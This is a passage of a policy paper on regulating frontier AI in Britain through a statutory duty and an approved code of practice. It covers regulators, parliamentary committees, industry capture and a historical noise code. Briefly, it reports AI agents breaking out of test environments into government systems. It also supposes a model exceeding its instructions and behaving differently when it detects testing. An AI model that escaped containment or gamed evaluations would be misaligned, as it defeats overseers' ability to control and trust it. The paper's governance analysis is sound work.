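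The duty is harder because it needs a connection with Britain. The obvious connection is supply, so anyone who offers a frontier model to British users would owe the duty, wherever they trained it, as under the EU AI Act. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) describe a requirement for certain digital and IT service providers based abroad to nominate a UK representative, generally within three months of coming under the rules. The nomination does not prevent legal action against the provider itself. An AI law could require the same, so that the regulator had somebody in Britain to contact.

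A duty based on supply would work best against companies with British customers to lose. It would do much less about a foreign laboratory that has no business in Britain and publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that Chinese developers increasingly release models this way, and that such models are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. British companies that build on these models could still have duties, but the foreign developer could ignore a conviction.

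Drafters would also have to decide whether the duty begins at release. A duty that began at release would not cover accidents during training or internal use. Parliament could make any company that sells a frontier model in Britain responsible for how it handles all its frontier models, including unreleased ones. However, the evidence would often be on servers abroad.

Britain has two partly suitable candidates for a regulator. HSE has decades of experience with codes and prosecutions. AISI has the technical staff, numbering more than 100 according to the AI minister (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). But AISI depends on developers' cooperation. As the committee points out, this does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or learn of an incident. It also does not guarantee that a company will act when AISI disagrees with the company's safety assessment.

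Giving AISI the powers to approve codes and prosecute would be simple, but developers might stop talking to it openly. The committee favours a regulator separate from AISI. Separation would preserve that openness only if AISI withheld from the regulator some of what it learned, and the regulator would then need its own testers. If the regulator could demand AISI's results, developers would have reason to be as guarded with AISI as with the regulator.

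A legal right of access would ease this problem considerably, because developers could then withdraw their cooperation only by leaving the British market. Access matters more than exactly how the two bodies divide the work, because a regulator that could not examine models would have trouble drafting a useful code, let alone proving that someone had departed from it.

### What the two committees proposed

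The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November 2026, after incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and gained access to government systems. It identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. An approved code could fill some of them, but only if Parliament first created a legal duty for the code to support.

| Gap identified by the committee | Could an approved code fill it? |
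|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Partly: a code could set thresholds, but ministers or Parliament should decide how much risk is acceptable |
| No statutory power of access to models | No: this needs legislation |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Largely: a code could call for outside tests |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Largely, if the duty covers unreleased models |
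| No required safety evidence before release | Largely: a code could call for a safety case |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Partly: a fixed deadline fits better in regulations |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | No: a regulator would need something like a prohibition notice |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Partly: only for developers within the law's reach |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Indirectly, as evidence in negligence claims |
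| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No: this needs legislation |

A code could largely address three of the ten. The committee recommends five approaches and thinks none would be enough alone: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

The proposed duty to prevent harm is the closest that a parliamentary committee has come to the general duty that an approved code would need. An unqualified duty to prevent harm would be stricter than section 3, because developers could not defend themselves by showing that they had done everything reasonably practicable. Frontier models have so many uses that nearly every developer would eventually commit an offence. Parliament would probably have to add the usual "reasonably practicable" qualifier or limit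 the duty to severe harms.

The committee also wants regulation to become more flexible as the technology changes, which is the traditional argument for codes. It insists that the government, accountable to Parliament, decide what risk is acceptable. Requiring a minister's consent to each code, as section 16 does, would partly meet that demand.

Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion based on different concerns, including discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy when an AI system harms them. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee called for legislation covering the whole AI supply chain. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules.

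That regulator would have a much wider job than supervising a handful of frontier developers. HSE's experience suggests that one body can manage many codes for different hazards, from docks to legionella. But weekly complaints about recruitment software and facial recognition could take up most of the regulator's time, leaving little for rare catastrophic risks. A frontier code would therefore need its own team and budget within the regulator.

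### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

On 19 October 2026, the government proposed some powers over AI in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and water, and for data centres and some digital companies. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that secondary legislation and consultation will follow.

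Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is more alarmed. She writes that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions for refusal. A developer could come within the rules as a "critical supplier" if an energy company used its model. She also objects that the government introduced the clause when Parliament had little time left to examine it.

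Her complaint about scrutiny is fair, but an ordinary sale to an energy company should not by itself bring a developer under the supplier rules. Under the Bill as introduced, a regulator must designate each critical supplier individually. The supplier must meet set conditions, and the regulator must first consult and consider the supplier's written response. In an example from the explanatory notes, a company that makes sensors for a water utility loses its designation once the utility switches to another product, because the company's failure could no longer disrupt the water supply. On that reasoning, a developer would not become critical because its model drafts an electricity company's letters, but it might if the model helped to balance the grid. Several regulators can designate the same supplier if they coordinate, so a frontier developer could answer to the energy, water and data regulators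 at once, none of which specialises in AI.

Clauses 36 to 39 of UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) contain a power to make a code. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 36* (2026), Narayan told MPs that the Secretary of State could issue a code recommending steps to help regulated entities comply with their duties. This is perhaps the closest that current British legislation comes to a frontier AI code, but those duties concern the security of networks and information systems. Whatever weight a court gave the code, a prosecutor therefore could not use it against a developer that had skipped its tests for biological weapons risks.

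Clause 37 would let the Secretary of State use regulations to change the rules on consultation and parliamentary scrutiny for that code. In UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones proposed removing this power, in response to a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines delegated powers. An AI bill would probably cause the same argument. A minister could use a similar power to update an AI code quickly after an incident, or to avoid hearing from critics. Parliament could instead write a separate emergency procedure into the Act, with a short time limit on any code approved that way.

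The Bill's rules on reporting incidents are a better model. An operator of an essential service must send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a full one within 72 hours. The Bill also widens the definition of an incident to include events that could do harm later, such as an attacker quietly gaining access to a network. If California's law had used similar wording, it might have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But these duties fall on the operator whose systems are affected. If a rogue model got into a water company's network, the water company would have to report it, but the model's developer would not, unless the rules covered the developer too.

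### The government's position

The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative plans, contained no AI bill. Westminster Brief reports that a minister told the Commons that month that existing regulations apply to AI at the point of use, with some voluntary requirements on top. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, replied that AISI's analysis of models before release had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. In a Lords debate in June, transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer contrasted the government's willingness to legislate on cybersecurity with its hesitation on AI safety.

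By October ministers were speaking more urgently but had not agreed on what to do. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, Narayan told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own products. He announced stronger cyber defences, a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and possible changes to the cyber bill, but no general duty.

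Andy Burnham, the prime minister, went further on 30 November, in an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He quoted a letter from AISI warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He then set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and developing AI for good while keeping it away from bad actors. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. A code could turn most of this into practical requirements, but Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", which Britain would lead during its G20 presidency in 2027.

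A week later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law requiring independent tests before release. He argued that no single country could pass one and that Britain might find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a regulator. That access is valuable because a government would want to know in advance about capabilities like those AISI had recently found in two OpenAI tools, which could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours.

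The risk to access is real but easy to overstate. Smith cites research by GovAI, a research organisation, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU has a full AI law, yet about nine in ten releases still arrived there on time. Britain had no frontier AI law, so its delays must have had other causes. But the EU is a much bigger market, and a developer might be more willing to give up British customers than EU ones.

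Reynolds's claim that no single country could act is weaker, because the US state of California already regulates frontier developers, though it does not require independent tests before release. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

An approved code would also require less than the law Reynolds rejected, because a developer could use another method. Developers might still worry more about the general duty than about a testing requirement, because breaching the duty would be a crime and they could not be certain in advance what it required.

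Even if the G20 agreed that outsiders should verify developers' safety claims, Britain would still need a domestic law to make developers comply, and a code under a general duty would be one of the more adaptable options. To avoid delay, Parliament could pass the duty and the regulator's powers before any such agreement and leave the contents of the code until other countries had agreed on them.

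### An invented prosecution

Suppose Parliament has created a duty modelled on section 3 and copied sections 17 and 40, and the regulator has approved a code. The code calls for an outside assessor to test each new frontier model before staff use it internally. The assessor has to find out whether the model acts beyond its instructions.

A developer's London laboratory finishes a model in March and starts using it on the company's software the same week. The company's team has given it 3,000 test tasks and has not seen it exceed its instructions. No outsider tests it. By June nothing has gone wrong, but an employee reports the company to the regulator, which prosecutes.

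The prosecution must make the jury sure that the developer owed the duty, that the code was in force for that duty in March, and that staff used the model before any outside test. If the laboratory were in San Francisco, the prosecution might fail to prove the duty unless Parliament had legislated for work abroad. The company's logs should prove the rest, though the developer might argue that the first weeks were a trial and not "use", or that a consultant who read the test results counted as an outside assessor. A well-drafted code would define "use" and "outside assessor".

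The prosecution must also prove that the developer exposed the public to a material risk, which would be very difficult if the model had harmed nobody. Section 17 would shift this burden to the developer, because an outside test for unauthorised behaviour is clearly relevant to whether the model was dangerous.

The developer points to its 3,000 tests. A clean run of that length means, with 95% confidence, that the model exceeds its instructions in no more than about 1 in 1,000 such tasks. But if the model carried out 100,000 tasks between March and June, that rate would allow up to about 100 violations. The estimate also assumes that the test tasks resembled the real work and that the model behaved the same way when it could tell it was being tested. AISI's experience with GPT-6 Astra gives a jury reason to doubt the second assumption.

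The developer adds that it ran the model in a sandbox and monitored everything it did. These precautions may well have protected the public better than an outside test would have, but there is no accepted way to compare them. A test may reveal a danger in advance, a sandbox contains it and monitoring catches it in progress. In *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) notes that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. HSE also describes benchmarks for the safe use of AI as still developing.

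Legally, the developer has to show only that it met the duty, not that its method was as safe as the code's. In practice, a jury that has heard about the code will also want to know whether the developer's method was as good, and experts could not give the jury an agreed answer on either point. More in-house tests would be a particularly weak substitute for outside assessment, because an outside assessor is there to catch mistakes that the company's own staff all share.

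The developer's remaining defence is that waiting for an outside assessor was not reasonably practicable. If waiting would have cost £50 million, then using the earlier value of £2 million for each death prevented and HSE's factor of 10 for high risks to the public, the developer should have waited if the test would have prevented at least 2.5 deaths on average. For a disaster that would kill 10,000 people, this means at least a 1 in 4,000 chance that the test would have averted it. The verdict could then depend on whether that chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and no expert could honestly tell the jury which.

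If the jury cannot decide, the developer loses, which gives developers a strong reason to arrange the outside test. But if developers can never show that an alternative is good enough, the test is effectively compulsory, and Parliament should require it openly in regulations.

A fairer arrangement would let a developer ask the regulator to accept an alternative to the test before using the model. The regulator's specialists could compare the methods in March, with access to the model and time to ask for more evidence. If they agreed in writing, the developer could show that agreement to a court. A developer that used the model without running the test or getting the agreement would have much less reason to complain about the burden of proof.

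## Could developers capture the code?

Developers would have a lot of influence over an approved code for frontier AI, because a regulator would struggle to write a useful one without their help. The drafting of the EU Code suggests that lobbying can weaken a code, but that independent drafters can still keep some measures developers dislike.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as industry influence that leads to a policy against the public interest. By that definition, a developer that persuades a regulator to drop a test that does not work has not captured the regulator, because the public loses nothing. But the regulator may have to rely on the developer to find out whether the test works.

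### How capture could happen

According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely where technology changes fast, the industry knows more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions.

Suppose a regulator asks five developers how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Each recommends the test it already runs, and none mentions a harder test that its model would probably fail. The regulator ends up with an easy test, although nobody has lied or offered a bribe. Dean Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that capture need not be corrupt. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared debating them on those details to arguing with the military about its own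 statistics.

Basing the code on developers' safety frameworks would increase the developers' influence. Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the agenda for regulation. Officials who start from these frameworks will probably spend their time choosing between existing practices, and may never consider a precaution that no company uses. SaferAI's scoring suggests they could miss a lot, since a code made from the best existing commitments would earn only 54% of the available marks.

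People also move between governments and developers. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted it. An official who hopes to work for a developer in two years might avoid antagonizing it now. But a regulator that refused to hire from developers would exclude many of the people who understand the models, so a waiting period before officials can join a company they have regulated seems more sensible than a ban.

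### Too weak or too expensive

A captured code could require too little of developers, or it could require things that only the largest can afford. Suppose it requires an outside evaluation that costs £2 million per model. That is 0.04% of revenue for a developer that earns £5 billion a year, but 10% for a start-up that earns £20 million. The code is optional, so the start-up could use a cheaper method, but if prosecuted it would have to prove that the method was good enough. A large company can more easily pay for the experts and lawyers needed to prove this, so the reverse burden makes an expensive code harder on small firms.

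Companies have used safety codes against rivals before. In 1980, a fire safety association voted on a proposal to allow plastic conduit in its model electrical code, which many states turned into law. American makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that antitrust laws applied to this conduct.

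Most of the experts in the 2024 study were more worried about weak rules, or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One reasoned that regulatory costs could hardly keep anyone out of a market where a training run costs a billion dollars. The other thought that developers had not yet succeeded commercially and so had little to protect. That is no longer true of the largest developers.

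A code can also have both faults. The former staffer suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would save them from spending more while forcing competitors to catch up. A code based on the large companies' frameworks could have that effect.

An expensive measure is more likely to be a sign of capture if it removes little risk and the largest developers already have it in place. Expense alone does not show capture, because the general duty can itself require costly precautions, and a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. If a measure is worth the money, AISI could run any tests it requires for small developers free of charge, which would be safer than exempting them.

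### How strong is the evidence of capture?

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. For each channel of industry influence, they counted the interviews in which experts identified it as important.

| Channel of influence | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by promoting a company's own policy as the default | 15 |
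| Lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Funding or supporting academics | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| The prestige of technology executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These figures show what informed people worried about, not how often companies changed a policy. The sample was small and not random, and it included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer also showed participants a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

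*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture in 100 news articles. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. But the study covers only articles about the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and three AI summits, when lobbying was probably most intense. A company can also make such a claim without changing anyone's mind. The EU Code provides better evidence because outsiders can compare its drafts.

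### Complaints about the EU Code

*Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, draws on interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers. It reports that model developers had workshops with the independent chairs drafting the Code, and that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the groups' sources, never received the minutes. In their own meetings, these organisations submitted written questions in advance and voted on which ones the officials should answer. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, when they heard that only minor changes were still possible. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

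*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesman denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the chairs' account in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), which lists the workshops for developers among the main features of the process.

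A better defence of the chairs is that they had no financial interests in the industry and considered 354 written responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. Drafters also have good reason to ask a company whether it can carry out a measure, but that does not explain why the other participants could not see the minutes.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped run the process, and complained to the European Ombudsman, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The lead firm, Wavestone, had received a "Partner of the Year" award from Microsoft. The consultants did not write the Code, but insiders said they summarised written responses for the drafters. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest.

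Complaints continued until the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that the Commission had given leading American companies exclusive access to the latest text. They argued that companies were threatening not to sign as leverage, because some officials had come to judge the Code by how many large companies signed it. Developers could not use this threat against a British approved code, since section 17 would apply to them without a signature. They could still threaten to withhold their models from British users or from AISI, and ministers already worry about this.

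### Which measures survived

| Measure | What happened before the final text | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical performance indicators | The third draft dropped them | Left out |
| Assessing large-scale illegal discrimination | The third draft made it optional in most cases | Developers must consider whether risks to fundamental rights are systemic |
| Whistleblower protection | Earlier drafts included it | Removed |
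| Testing by outside evaluators | Industry bodies called it "burdensome" | Kept, with an exception for models similar to ones already judged safe |
| Published summaries of safety reports | Some members of the European Parliament complained of late cuts | Kept |

The removal of whistleblower protection and numerical indicators matters most for a British code. Employees are often the only people who know that a company has skipped a test, and a court could apply a numerical target more easily than a duty to do what is "appropriate".

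The change on discrimination is the best evidence of lobbying. In lobbying papers for EU member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that this risk should be optional, and the third draft made it optional. The shared wording suggests that the two companies coordinated or copied from the same source, but it does not prove that they caused the change, because the chairs were also trying to simplify the text and had hundreds of responses to consider. Rights groups then objected. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the AI Act names discrimination as an example of the risks involved. The final text dropped the division between compulsory and optional risks, so public criticism probably helped.

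The law firm Slaughter and May reported that outside testing survived although industry bodies opposed it. One participant told the campaigners that companies had pushed back much harder on copyright than on outside testing or reducing risks. Developers may therefore have had less to lose from the safety measures that survived than from the copyright rules. A British regulator should not assume that an expensive safety measure would survive as easily.

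Torchio and Goodger (2025) compared all four versions of the Code in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*. They found significant concessions to industry, especially in the last few months of drafting, but still considered the result an acceptable compromise. Henry Papadatos, who had given the drafters feedback, was more positive in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). He argued that the Code went beyond companies' existing practice by requiring them to estimate the probability and severity of harm and to use outside evaluators. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that industry groups still called the final Code too prescriptive.

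Developers therefore seem to have weakened the Code without capturing it. The harmonised standards that may eventually replace it could be more vulnerable to capture. They would have more legal weight, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that the technology industry dominates the bodies that write them. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman questions Commission's lack of transparency* reports that these bodies also do not have to publish minutes of their meetings with the Commission, which led the Ombudsman to open an inquiry.

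### Who would speak for the people at risk?

Workplace safety has unions to help guard against capture, and AI has no equivalent. Under the 1974 Act, ministers appoint some members of HSE's board after consulting employers' organisations and others after consulting organisations that represent employees. When HSE revised its docks code, the Unite union could speak for people who might die if the code was too weak. Dockworkers know the hazards from experience, and their subscriptions pay for officials who can read a long draft.

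An employer that wants to weaken a code has to argue with unions, which understand the subject and have a direct interest in the result. Unions do not always get what they want, as their long campaign for a maximum workplace temperature shows.

A biological attack or a loss of control over a model could harm almost anyone. The people at risk have no union to represent them, and most have never seen a safety test. Several groups could partly make up for this.

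| Possible representative | What it could contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own staff | Knowledge of what the company really does | Their pay and careers depend on the developer |
| Hospitals, banks and other likely victims of cyberattacks | Technical staff and a direct interest in safety | They may care mainly about their own systems |
| Campaign groups | Independence from developers | Few staff, and disagreement about which risks matter most |
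| Academic scientists | Technical knowledge | Some rely on developers for money or computing power |
| A public advocate funded by the state | A duty to argue for the public | The government controls its budget |

Campaign groups did much of this work on the EU Code, but many had only one or two people following the whole process. They also had different priorities. Groups that worked on discrimination objected when the drafters ranked it below weapons and loss of control, which other groups consider the greatest dangers. A single seat for "civil society" would therefore leave one side unrepresented.

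A public advocate is probably the closest substitute for a union, if it has its own technical staff. Parliament could give it the right to see every draft when developers do, and require the regulator to answer its objections in writing. It would still lack a union's experience of the hazard, so it would need to hear from developers' staff in confidence. The whistleblower protection that disappeared from the EU Code would be particularly useful for this.

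### Competition law

Developers that agreed on safety standards among themselves could also break competition law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, publicly agreed with him the same day. Less than a week later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the four claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less.

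Huamani (2026) reported for the same agency that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They will have to show that the public statements amounted to an agreement, which may be difficult. An agreement to run the same safety test should be easier to defend than one to release models more slowly, but a code could have both effects. If it called for an outside assessment before anyone used a model, every developer would have to wait for the assessor.

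Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said there was no need to wait for one. Some critics see the request as an attempt at capture. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Altman's answer is some evidence that the industry had no common plan to get special treatment.

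The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, put the question to antitrust experts in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The most common answer was that companies needed no exemption but would benefit from official guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Chamber chose the experts, did not name them and did not report how many gave each answer, so their responses are better evidence of the arguments experts make than of how widely experts agree with them.

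Britain's Competition Act 1998 does not prohibit agreements made to comply with a legal requirement. But companies do not have to follow an approved code, so this exclusion might not cover an agreement to follow one. A regulator could avoid most of the problem by consulting developers separately and writing the code itself. Each developer would then be responding to the regulator instead of making a deal with its rivals. If developers had to meet, an official could chair the meeting, keep them from discussing prices or release dates, and publish the minutes.

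### Which safeguards have worked?

Public funding for independent experts has the best record so far. The EU's chairs were unpaid, but the AI Office organised and supported their work, and they kept outside testing in the code despite industry opposition. In Britain, AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found attacks that people would not have expected from OpenAI's published results. A regulator with access to such expertise would not have to accept a developer's word that a test was impractical. Wei and colleagues also recommend more technical expertise in government, though they call their remedies preliminary.

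Open consultation has sometimes worked. It probably helped to restore the EU Code's treatment of discrimination, and consultation on L24 led HSE to put a provision on protective clothing back in the code. But HSE also withdrew its management code against the wishes of most respondents who expressed a view. Consultation works best when outsiders see the same draft as developers, and see it early enough to change it.

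Consultation would be more effective if the regulator published every submission and explained each important change between drafts. The same should apply to papers that companies send to other parts of government, since the identical wording from Google and Microsoft appeared in papers for member states. But most of the experts in the 2024 study doubted that transparency would be enough on its own, and publishing documents does little good if nobody has time to read them.

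Requiring a minister's consent makes an elected politician responsible for the code and could check a regulator that had grown too close to the industry. But developers can lobby ministers too. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a week after Meta and Google criticised the EU Code, the responsible commissioner promised it would not create "any extra burden". Consent would be a stronger safeguard if ministers had to publish their reasons and disclose their meetings with developers.

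The power to approve only part of an outside code would let a British regulator reject a clause that served developers or shut out their rivals. There is no clear example of HSE using this power on a code written by industry, and New Zealand's new arrangements for industry-written codes are too recent to judge. Partial approval also cannot add a safeguard that the industry left out, and omissions are likely to be the main fault of a weak code. If the regulator wrote the code itself, it could add the missing safeguards.

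## Would a code fix safety standards too early?

An approved code could fix standards too early. Developers would aim to satisfy its wording, courts would treat that wording as the measure of reasonable care, and the regulator would revise it more slowly than knowledge advanced. All of this happened with an official British code on noise at work between 1972 and 1990. But the history of noise control shows that waiting for better evidence can leave people unprotected for decades.

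### How practice freezes

Suppose an AI code calls for developers to test each model with 200 written questions about making biological weapons. Developers hire staff and build software around that test. A researcher at one company then designs a better test, in which novices try laboratory tasks with the model's help. Her manager learns that the code does not require it and spends the money elsewhere. The regulator hears about the better test, but to change the code it has to draft a revision, consult on it and obtain a minister's consent. The old test therefore remains the standard, even though everyone has behaved fairly sensibly.

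Lord Robens wanted codes partly because they are easier to revise than regulations, so a code should fix standards less firmly than a regulation would. It could still fix them more firmly than a general duty alone.

### The 1972 noise code

The judgments in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011) describe the process in unusual detail. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15. For 18 years the noise there averaged about 85 decibels over a working day. It caused her slight hearing loss and contributed slightly to her tinnitus. The trial judge valued the two injuries at £5,000 in total.

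The Department of Employment published a code of practice on noise in 1972. A sub-committee of an advisory body that represented employers and workers spent a year preparing it, using the best research available. The code limited steady noise over an eight-hour day to 90 decibels. An employer that could not reduce noise to that level had to provide ear protectors. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so noise at 85 decibels carries about a third of the energy of noise at 90.

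The code was older than the 1974 Act, so it was not an approved code and section 17 did not apply to it. Its drafters called the 90-decibel limit a maximum acceptable level, not a desirable one, and warned that it might not protect people whose hearing is more easily damaged. They did not estimate how many such people there were.

Estimates soon followed in laboratory tables in 1973, an international standard in 1975 and a British Standard in 1976. In December 1982 the hosiery maker Pretty Polly used the international figures in an internal memorandum, which put the risk of hearing damage after 40 years at 21% for workers exposed to 90 decibels, 10% at 85 and zero at 80. The trial judge found that cost never justified failing to offer ear protectors below 90 decibels.

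Yet most employers kept using 90 decibels as their limit. An engineer who advised them testified that he always recommended this until the late 1980s. He agreed that his advice had addressed how to comply with the law and the code, not how to avoid foreseeable harm to the workforce. Inspectors concentrated on the many factories that were still above 90 decibels. One inspector measured 89 decibels at Pretty Polly in 1975 and made no recommendations. When the textile group Courtaulds decided to protect workers exposed to more than 85 decibels, its noise committee discussed how hard it was to get people to comply without the code's backing.

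A government committee reviewed the 90-decibel limit and kept it in 1975 as the most practicable standard, though it wanted the limit reconsidered regularly. HSE proposed regulations and an approved code in 1981, still based on 90 decibels, but never brought them into force. The European Commission proposed a limit of 85 decibels in 1982 and withdrew it two years later, after industry objected. A milder European directive in 1986 required employers to make ear protectors available above 85 decibels and ensure that workers wore them above 90. British regulations implementing the directive took effect on 1 January 1990.

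### When employers became liable

The courts disagreed by up to 12 years about when employers should have done more than the code required.

| Decision | Employers with average knowledge | Better-informed employers |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge, 2007 | 1 January 1990 | Start of 1985 |
| Court of Appeal, 2009, in negligence | January 1988 | Late 1983, including Mrs Baker's employer |
| Court of Appeal, 2009, under the Factories Act 1961 | January 1978 | January 1978 |
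| Supreme Court majority, 2011 | 1 January 1990 | Start of 1985 |
| Lord Kerr, dissenting | Late 1970s | Late 1970s |

The trial judge thought that expecting employers to ignore clear official guidance would set too high a standard. An average employer could therefore rely on the code until a 1987 consultation paper made the new directive widely known. He allowed employers two years from then to introduce protection. Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had understood the risk by the start of 1983, so after the same two-year allowance they were liable from the start of 1985.

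The Court of Appeal was stricter. The Factories Act required workplaces to be safe so far as was reasonably practicable, and the court saw no reason why an official body's view of acceptable risk should affect that requirement. It awarded Mrs Baker two-thirds of the £5,000.

The Supreme Court reversed this by three votes to two, and she received nothing. The majority held that "safe" must be judged by the knowledge and standards of the time. Lord Mance pointed out that the risk has no natural cut-off. According to the British Standard, 40 years of noise at 86, 85 or 84 decibels raised the proportion of 60-year-olds with a given hearing loss by about 6, 5 or 4 percentage points. Somebody had to choose a cut-off, and the code had set one. He also rejected the idea that the cost of a precaution must substantially outweigh the risk before an employer can refuse to take the precaution. That remark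 was not needed to decide the case, but it is hard to reconcile with HSE's test of gross disproportion.

Lord Kerr, who dissented along with Lord Clarke, replied that the code was "certainly not a blueprint for inaction". The code the employers relied on had warned them that some workers might lose their hearing, and from 1976 they could have calculated roughly how many. In his view, the employers' advisers had asked the wrong question, and the law should not deny people protection because they are a minority.

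On the facts, Lord Kerr has the better argument, since ear protectors were cheap and the damage was permanent. But the majority's rule makes an official code worth following. Employers would get little certainty from a code if a court could decide 30 years later that they should have known better.

### Would an AI code protect developers for as long?

A code would probably not fix safety standards too early. Lord Dyson, in the majority, said that following a code may be no defence if interested parties lobbied for a lower standard, if everyone in the industry has become resigned to the danger, or if the code has fallen behind the technology and the science. An employer that knows, or ought to know, that its guidance is out of date cannot keep relying on it.

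Frontier developers would be more like Courtaulds than Mrs Baker's employer, because they employ many of the people most likely to notice that a code is out of date. Understanding of noise also changed little after 1976, whereas researchers often discover new things about AI models. A developer would therefore find it harder to argue that it had reasonably relied on the code.

However, a court can only correct the standard after the event. The UK Supreme Court gave judgment more than 21 years after the period it was considering. Its rule also puts firms that investigate a danger at a disadvantage. The trial judge admitted that it was unattractive for companies with safety departments to be worse off than those that "wallow in relative ignorance". A developer's lawyers might prefer its researchers not to look for dangers outside the code. Drafters could deal with this by making the code require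 developers to search for new dangers.

### America's 1971 exposure limits

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator, had a similar problem with binding limits. Congress gave the new agency up to two years to adopt existing federal and industry standards without the usual rule-making procedure. In 1971 it adopted about 400 this way, mostly limits on airborne chemicals from a list that a professional body had drawn up in 1968.

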